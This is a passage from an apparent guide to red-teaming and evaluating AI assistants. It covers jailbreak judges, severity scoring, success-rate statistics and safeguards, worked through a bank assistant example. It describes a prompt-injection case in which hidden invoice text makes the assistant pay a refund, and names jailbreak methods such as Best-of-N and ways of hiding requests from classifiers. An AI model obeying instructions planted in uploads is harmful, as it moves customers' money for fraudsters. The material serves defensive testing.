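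The rules also have to specify whether an incompetent answer counts as a success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, human labellers counted incompetent replies, such as malicious code that does not run, as harmful because the model had tried to comply. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges whose definitions differ in a similar way. JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete or fictionalised answer as a success, while JailMeter requires a fairly complete one. Either choice is defensible, since willingness to comply matters more to a team about to retrain the model, while the answer's usefulness matters more to one estimating how much damage an attacker could do. Readers need to know which definition the judge applied to make sense of a success rate.

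Even careful people disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. For one of the two datasets that Mu used, three annotators labelled each of 400 responses as a failed, partial or successful jailbreak. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes are therefore on responses that people would also label differently.

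### Scoring severity

Failures need to be ranked by severity, because a simple count treats an assistant that swears the same as one that helps someone attack a hospital. In November 2026, Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments, published a scheme for judging cyber misuse. The scheme, described in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), gives each conversation two scores.

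The first score, request posture, measures what the user asked for. Graders set it from the prompt alone, before they read the reply, because the same prompt looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one. The second score, capability uplift, measures how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. To set it, graders ask what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who receives working code only has to find a target.

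Together, the two scores give a severity level: P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less helpful a reply has to be to count as a failure. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They also ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester, and score what the user requested. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

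In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A model judge counted a reply as a violation if it helped with an attack and was specific enough to use. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, had the highest rate, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

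Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that models need it. Judge error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 44% to 1%, but the figures for the best two models are less reliable. One per cent of 1,849 replies is about 18, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100 would produce about that many. The test also used single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code.

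The bank could use this scheme for fraud, but not for the customer in distress. That customer's request is innocent, so a low score for request posture would reduce the severity score of what may be the bank's worst failure. For harm to the user, it makes more sense to score only the reply, based on what the customer might do after reading it.

In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of another scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which grades the jailbreak technique instead of a single conversation. It adds up scores for four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the total seems to understate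 the danger, but they can't lower it.

A technique that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

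The two schemes could therefore give the same conversation opposite ratings. If a user names a victim and the model supplies a scanner no better than the free ones, the conversation is a critical finding under Scale's scheme and level 0 under Anthropic's draft. Scale's score is more useful for deciding whether the model behaved badly, and Anthropic's for deciding how urgently to respond. A report should state which of these purposes its severity levels serve.

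### Keyword rules, model judges and experts

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, such as counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Red-Bandit's 93% success rate against GPT-4o came from such a rule. A keyword rule scores the same reply the same way every time, but it can count a useless reply as a success because the refusal phrase is missing. It can also miss successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an attack that scored 0% on every model under a keyword rule and up to 43% on GPT models under a different judge. Fixed rules work very well when a failure leaves a trace that a program can check. For example, the bank can detect wrongful refunds from its test ledger alone.

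Model judges read the reply itself. Mu tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of them rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that only their methods differed. The best was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. It checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the rest of the answer is. Judges that relied mainly on a single overall verdict did worse.

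Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks. About a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge flagged were false alarms. Both sets were in English, and each came from a team that had also built one of the six judges. JADES did best on the other team's set as well as its own team's, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for its results.

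The same judge can score very differently from one test to the next. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which checked judges on attacks with and without defences in place, found 82% agreement in one setting and 90% in the other. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on a small Llama model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's replies.

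For those last figures, the researchers collected 6,642 human labels and concluded that four judges did little better than chance on average. But they only labelled replies that another judge had already flagged, then balanced the harmful and harmless ones for the comparison. This removed the obvious refusals that judges get right, so the result applies to hard cases, not a whole test log. The judges were also fairly old open models. The study's figures for how many of the flagged replies were really harmful are inconsistent, with 78% printed beside a count that works out at 22%.

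It is still a useful warning, because a determined search produces cases that are hard to judge. One of the attacks in the study, Best-of-N, changes characters in a prompt at random and tries up to 10,000 times. Each try is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. An attacker model trained with rewards from a judge can learn to fool the judge, as NVIDIA's did with garak's malware detector. Novelty rewards don't prevent this, because they also reward new ways of fooling the judge.

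Adding more judges may not help either, since they may agree only because they share a weakness. The researchers found that the four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong on some kinds of request.

The bank should save its experts for verdicts that need their knowledge. If a mental health specialist spends five minutes on each conversation, the 20 hours in the bank's plan cover 240 conversations. The team had run 230 conversations with customers in distress by the halfway point, so the specialist could read all of those but would have less than an hour left to run new ones. A sensible compromise is to have a model judge score every conversation with a structured set of questions, and have the specialist read all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

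### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. To measure them, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend putting both numbers into a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

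true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the bank's judge flags 40 of 500 replies, an observed rate of 8%. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.96.

true rate = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.86 ≈ 4.7%

About 23 of the 500 replies are real failures. The judge catches 21 of them and misses two. It also wrongly flags 4% of the other 477 replies, which adds 19 false alarms and brings the total to 40 flags. Nearly half the flags are wrong despite this low error rate, because acceptable replies far outnumber failures.

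The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the bank only estimated the judge's error rates. If people labelled 100 real failures and 100 acceptable replies, the method that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 9%. With 1,000 acceptable replies instead of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 2% to 8%. Labelling more failures would barely change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms. With only 40 flags, it would be simpler for a person to read them all, then check a sample of the other 460 replies for missed failures. The formula is more useful when there are thousands of flags.

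The correction works badly with a weak judge. Its denominator, called Youden's J, is 0.86 in the bank's example and would be 0 for a judge that guessed at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. If J were 0.2, overestimating specificity by two percentage points would shift the result by around ten points. Even with the bank's fairly good judge, the estimate is sensitive to the specificity figure and would be 2.4% at 0.94 and 6.8% at 0.98. If the judge flags less than 4% of the replies, the formula gives a negative rate, which usually means that the sample was too small or the specificity was wrong.

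Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be measured once and used for every model if its mistakes depend only on whether a reply is right or wrong. That condition failed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), where one judge marking biology answers had a J of 0.38 for one small model and only 0.09 for another. In the worst case, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better one was worse. The study used exam questions rather than attacks, but the variation in HarmBench's results suggests that safety judges have the same problem. The bank should therefore measure its judge's error rates again whenever the supplier changes the model or an engineer adds a filter.

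No formula can correct the results of a judge that misses almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for live transaction agents, similar in purpose to the bank's assistant, that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one part of the study, it flagged nothing. Suppose the bank's judge had a sensitivity of 0.2 and never raised a false alarm, and that the assistant failed in 10% of conversations. The judge would have a 13% chance of flagging nothing in 100 conversations, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate would then be zero. To find out whether a judge that flags nothing works, people have to read replies it passed or test it on known failures.

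### What an attack success rate counts

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out, what studies usually report is the share of goals that an attacker achieved. A goal is something like "get a wrongful refund", and the attacker may have several attempts at it. With n goals and up to k attempts at each,

attack success rate within k attempts = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

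where S is 1 if the judge counts at least one of the k replies for that goal as a failure by the target, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank makes ten attempts at each of 20 goals. Twelve of the 200 replies are failures, all on three goals, and only one of the twelve came on a first attempt. The bank could report a rate of 5% of first attempts, 6% of all replies, or 15% of goals within ten attempts. All three are correct, and a reader who sees only "attack success rate" can't tell which one the bank used.

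Three other choices affect the success rate. The attacker may have to use one fixed jailbreak for every goal or may choose a different one for each. The team may report results on the same goals it used to develop the attacks, which makes success easier, or on new goals. It may have developed the attacks against the target itself or against another model. A report should state these choices, the product version, the judge and the judge's measured error rates.

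### When two rates can be compared

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, comparing two success rates is meaningful only if both estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. The paper likens a careless comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

Its main example of mismatched attempts is Generation Exploitation, a method that looks for settings that make a model more likely to comply. The method's inventors reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. But for Generation Exploitation, the judge scored the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while GCG had only one reply per request. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the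 time.

The researchers then tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that makes its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the difference of five percentage points may not mean much, but a new jailbreak should at least have to beat simple repetition.

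Goals can also fail to match the policies they are meant to violate. Those 160 requests came from that same earlier study and were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The success rates above 80% that the earlier study reported for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence about either model's safety. Success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because one category may contain easier requests than another.

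Two teams that use the same judge can still get success rates that aren't comparable, because the judge's error rates can differ between models. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both model A and model B, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. On A, it correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, for an observed success rate of 46%. On B, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for an observed rate of 60%. B's observed rate is 14 points higher even though attacks succeed equally often on both models.

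Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In results the paper cites, a rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

By these standards, most comparisons between numbers from different papers are unreliable. A team comparing two versions of its own product can make a much more reliable comparison by keeping the goals, the number of attempts and the judge the same, and having people label a sample of replies from each version to check that the judge's errors haven't changed. The bank should also save every reply, because it can't calculate a success rate for first attempts later if it stored only the best result for each goal.

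### What repeated attempts add

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on every try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But a 1% success rate on first attempts could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of working, or that 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a prompt would always give the same result. The three patterns below have the same success rate on first attempts.

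| Pattern | Success within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% of prompts work half the time, the rest never | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% of prompts always work, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testers can tell these patterns apart only by repeating individual prompts. The patterns also call for different fixes. In the last pattern, an engineer can study the few bad prompts. In the first, no particular prompts stand out, so limiting the number of attempts may be more useful.

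Prompts in a real test usually differ in their chance of success, and those chances can change. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes an experiment that made two Llama 2 models' replies more random. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% over most of the range tested, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more prompts went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one.

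Published success rates are based on different numbers of attempts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers succeed with prompt injections about half the time when they have ten tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt, such as 5.7% for jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon. These figures would not be comparable even if they covered the same kind of attack. If the attacker repeated each attack independently, a 5.7% success rate on one attempt could stay at 5.7% over ten, if some attacks always work and the rest never do, or rise to as much as 44%, if every attack has the same chance of working. An attacker who learned from each reply might do better still.

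Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of a perfectly safe model's replies, then after 100 attempts at each goal it would have flagged at least one reply for 63% of the goals. The team would report a 63% success rate even though no attack worked. The correction formula doesn't fix this if the team uses error rates for single replies, because the result for each goal depends on 100 verdicts. The simplest remedy is for a person to check a flagged reply before the goal counts as achieved. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

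### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bank runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual way to set a limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The bank can then state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on this kind of test is below about 1%. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

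The word "independent" matters a great deal here. If the bank ran 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, it has really done 30 tests and the upper limit is 9.5%. Prompts written from the same template cause a milder version of the problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

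Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) is how strongly results within a family resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 300 prompts give about as much information as 88 independent prompts.

In a paper published in July 2026, Kaur examines how much a clean result should change someone's mind about rare failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14 after 520 prompts (the size of the AdvBench benchmark) with no failures. If the choice is instead between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by less than a quarter, because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

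The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed for a 5% chance of missing it | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

From this, Kaur proves that any fixed budget has a limit. Even if 100,000 independent tests produce no failures, they can't halve the odds of a given failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The proof is sound, but it depends on comparing each rate with one half as large. If the alternative is a model that almost never fails, about half as many tests are enough, though 100,000 are still too few for a failure rate of one in a million.

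The paper also shows that a clean result can be strong evidence. In the example comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean tests provide about 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 tests with a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures. For rates below about 1 in 750, a single failure is more informative than a clean result, and it counts against the model.

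Skilled testers can sometimes get past the limit, because they don't sample prompts at random. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they fail to break the bank's assistant, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many messages the experts send, because each message depends on the replies before it. To repeat the test, the bank would need a different team starting from scratch.

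Those percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and hardly anybody measures the real ones. The bank could estimate the first by giving its testers several versions of the assistant with a known flaw and counting how many they break. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a version that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the testers could break almost any model, the bank learns little about how safe this one is when they break it.

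Kaur then audits eight public test suites. If a model's failure rate dropped from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement would be 15% to 59%, depending on the suite. Detecting it reliably, 80% of the time, would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate when no failures appear, which is an easier task. The failure rates are assumptions, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. *XSTest*, for example, mainly tests over-refusal.

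A preliminary audit of nine documents from AI developers found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents reported how similar the results were within a group of prompts. In the model card for Claude 2, the model did worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers therefore can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters because each user receives a single response, not an average. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the audit is weak evidence about what developers publish now. Developers can still easily follow its advice to report the number of failures, prompts, and responses per prompt, along with the upper limit.

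### Why a search does not measure ordinary use

A search is designed to find failures, so the share of its prompts that succeed depends on how good the search is. In the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one attacker model's questions and to more than 40% of another's. Neither rate measures how often the chatbot would offend an ordinary customer.

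A test with no failures has the same limitation. If none of 300 test prompts produces a failure, the 1% limit applies only to prompts like those 300. Kaur points out that it places no limit on failures among real users unless there is reason to think their messages are similar. In a comparison with 9,089 real chatbot queries, prompts from two well-known benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference is expected because the benchmarks test attacks, and it doesn't show whether their prompts resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

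To estimate how often failures happen, the bank has to combine test results with information about its traffic. Halfway through the project, 7 of 60 documents with hidden instructions, or about 12%, had produced a wrongful refund. Suppose customers upload 100,000 documents a month and 200 of them are malicious. If the fraudsters' documents work as well as the testers', the bank will pay about 23 wrongful refunds a month, or one for every 4,300 uploads. The bank can use the 12% rate to compare safeguards and the monthly estimate to decide how much to spend on them, but the estimate depends as much on the guess of 200 malicious documents as on the tests.

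A random sample of ordinary conversations is better than any attack for estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use. The bank could have people read 300 randomly chosen conversations from a trial launch, with customers' privacy protected. If none contains a failure, the failure rate in ordinary use during the trial was probably below 1%. But a random sample of 300 uploads would probably contain at most one malicious document, so the bank would still need its attack tests to learn what happens when a fraudster uploads one.

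## Turning a finding into a safeguard

Suppose a tester uploads an invoice to the bank's assistant and asks when payment is due. The assistant answers correctly, but the test ledger shows that it also paid a refund of one penny between two test accounts. It was following an instruction in a line of hidden text in the invoice. The transcript proves that the attack can work, but the engineers still don't know how often it works, which part of the invoice matters, or whether a fix for this invoice would stop similar attacks in other invoices.

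### From transcript to finding record

The tester starts by replaying the conversation in fresh sessions. If 7 of 20 replays end in a refund, the true success rate is probably between 15% and 59%, a wide range but enough to rule out a one-off failure.

Next, the tester cuts the invoice down to the parts that make the attack work, removing the logo, then the table of charges, and so on, and replaying the attack after each cut. Five replays per cut aren't enough. If an attack works 35% of the time, it will fail five times in a row about 12% of the time even when the removed part was irrelevant, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attack needed that part. Ten replays reduce the chance of this to about 1%. Suppose the logo, the white type and the polite wording turn out to make no difference, and the attack needs only an instruction to pay and an account number.

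The tester then tries rewording the instruction, translating it, moving it to a letter or a photograph, and asking for a change of address instead of a refund. The tester also records the variants that fail, because they show where the weakness ends. If the change of address works, the problem is wider than refunds, and the assistant may follow almost any instruction it reads in an upload.

Findings belong in the same group if one fix would probably stop them all, however different they look. Fourteen successful attack documents might exploit just two weaknesses: the model follows instructions in uploaded text, and the refund tool doesn't check whether the customer is owed a refund. Each weakness needs its own ticket, and the invoice should appear under both because it depends on both.

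The team then sets a severity. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks lists reasons to raise a score, one of which is that two open findings may be much worse together. The invoice is a moderate problem if refunds can go only to the customer's own card, but a serious one if another ticket shows that the tool will pay any account. Such combinations are easy to miss when every ticket has a different owner, so someone should read all the open tickets together before settling the scores.

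Each ticket also needs one named owner who can change the weak component. This is a payments engineer for the refund tool and whoever deals with the supplier for the model.

A finding record keeps all this in one place. Several of its fields can come from the threat model used in planning. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage other teams to borrow parts of that model.

| Field | Entry for the invoice |
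|---|---|
| System | Versions of the assistant, model, system prompt and classifier |
| Actor and access | Logged-in customer who can upload a document |
| Procedure | Full transcript, the file, the tool calls and the ledger entry |
| Reproduction | 7 of 20 replays |
| Smallest trigger | An instruction to pay and an account number |
| Variants | Works in letters and photographs; fails in file names |
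| Weaknesses | Model obeys uploaded text; refund tool does not check entitlement |
| Impact | One penny moved; a real attacker could take several hundred pounds |
| Severity | High, with the reason and the name of the person who decided |
| Owner and deadline | Payments engineer, five working days |
| Interim measure | Staff approve every refund in a conversation with an upload |
| Harmless counterparts | 20 honest invoices, some of which mention refunds |
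| Closing condition | The tool rejects every unauthorised variant, and honest refunds still go through |

Teams in a hurry tend to leave out the harmless counterparts to the attack prompts. Without them, an engineer can close the ticket by blocking every invoice, and nobody will notice until customers complain.

### Choosing where to fix it

The bank can act at eight different layers. The speeds below are rough estimates for a product of its size.

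| Layer | Speed | Main cost | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wording | Days | Staff time to agree on it | Disputes over what counts as a failure | Changes nothing until another layer enforces it |
| System prompt | Hours | Some over-refusal | Ordinary mistakes and unwanted topics | A jailbreak or injection can override it |
| Input and output classifiers | A day to several weeks | Computing and false alarms | Harmful text and attacks of a known type | Misses disguised text, new harms and routes that nobody connected to it |
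| Tool permissions | Days | Engineering, and some lost convenience | Harmful actions, even if an attacker controls the model | Allows harm within the permitted limits |
| Confirmation steps | Days | Delay and people's attention | Rare, expensive actions | People approve without reading |
| Account monitoring | Days to weeks | Investigators and some loss of privacy | Repeat attackers and patterns across many chats | Usually acts after the first harm |
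| Product changes | Weeks | Lost features | Every attack that needed the feature | Customers may turn to something less safe |
| Model training | Weeks to months | Data, computing and a full retest | Poor judgement across many wordings | New attacks still work, and other behaviour may get worse |

Combining safeguards can help a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared several of Anthropic's safeguards on prompts from a red-teaming exercise. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Safety training probably does better on plain requests than it did here, because the testers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers.

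Good classifiers can also fail because of the software around them. During that exercise, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the forbidden questions. The real cause was a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier raised an alarm. A larger gap came to light in August 2026, when *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had left its biology classifiers off for contractors' exchanges with its models. Before anyone spends weeks improving a classifier, an engineer should check that every route to the model passes through it.

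A quick fix may also burden users more than the finding justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. During the suspension, it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the finding, but if its tests are right, programmers are having more harmless work interrupted to block something attackers could easily get from other models.

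### Fixing the refund

The bank's fastest option is to block the phrase the tester hid in the invoice, but a fraudster can get round this in a minute by rewording the phrase or putting it in a picture. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested filters that look for text patterns and found that they worked well on familiar attacks but considerably less well on altered ones. Honest documents may also contain the phrase. If it appears in one in 200 of the bank's 100,000 monthly uploads, the filter will block about 500 honest documents a month to prevent, at best, the 23 wrongful refunds the bank expects.

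Limiting the refund tool works much better. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output at all. For the bank, this means asking what the tool would do with the worst request the model could send. At present, the model supplies an amount and an account number, and the tool pays. The engineer can move the important decisions into the tool's own code, which no invoice can rewrite:

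- The tool identifies the customer from the login and ignores any account number from the model.
- It refunds only a charge in that customer's records, once, to the original card and up to the original amount.
- It sends any refund above £50 to a member of staff.
- It allows each customer two automatic refunds a month.

If the average wrongful refund is £400, 23 of them cost the bank £9,200 a month. If 18 of them are for charges that never existed, the tool now rejects those. The other five can be at most £50 each without staff approval, or £250 in total. This cuts the monthly loss by 97%, although the invoices still cause the model to attempt wrongful refunds as often as before.

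Fraudsters will adapt by asking for refunds of real charges. If all 23 attempts then succeed at the £50 limit, the bank loses £1,150 a month, still an eighth of the original amount. Success may also attract more fraudsters, but the monthly limit means each would need many accounts to make much money.

The staff approval step is the weakest of the four. If honest customers request 300 refunds above £50 each month and each takes five minutes to check, staff will spend 25 hours a month checking them. Staff who have approved hundreds of honest requests may also stop looking closely. The approval screen should show the bank's own records instead of the assistant's summary, since the same invoice could have influenced the summary.

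Once the new checks pass their tests, the payments engineer can close the ticket for the refund tool. The ticket for the model stays open, because a hidden instruction could still make the assistant give a customer false information.

### Training a classifier on written rules

Permissions can't help when the harm is in the reply itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. For this kind of harm, Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues built the first version in these steps.

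1. Staff write the rules. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines.
2. A model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreak methods. An attacker model adds new attacks.
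4. The team adds a pool of harmless conversations and trains two classifiers. One checks the user's input. The other updates its score as the reply appears and can cut it off partway.
5. The team chooses the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false alarms below a set limit.

Developers can use red-team findings to improve this process by adding a rule when testers find a harm nobody had thought of, or a new way of altering the examples when they find a new disguise. Either change is more useful than adding a single transcript to the training data, because it produces examples across many subjects.

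To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Some of the best attempts produced very long replies that earned points from the automated judge without being especially useful. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be released.

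A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 real conversations sampled. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, though refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The paper's two main results therefore come from different systems, because it was the prototype that withstood the human testers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty turned up one universal jailbreak.

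The same process can fix false refusals. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model while working on a more precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company later removed most of those blocks. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests.

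### What the 2026 successor changed

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so that a classifier checking only the reply missed the harmful content. These attacks often make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. An attacker might still find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

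Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the user's message. This took more compute, so they added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic first and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

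In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model already computes while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no computation and tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The bank couldn't build such a probe for its rented model because it can't see those internal numbers.

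| System | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. It also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the researchers built their own version of the first design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third.

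The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in reasonable detail. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four. If vulnerabilities occurred independently at that rate, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system. Nobody found one in the two-stage system during the bounty programme either, but outside experts later broke that system with a lot of effort and automated tools.

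### Responding quickly to new attacks

Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should expect some jailbreaks to get through and concentrate on blocking each new type quickly. In their best method, a language model takes one observed attack and writes many variants with different harmful goals. It gets up to 1,000 attempts per attack type. The developer fine-tunes an input classifier on the variants and on harmless messages, then adjusts its threshold to keep refusals at about the same level.

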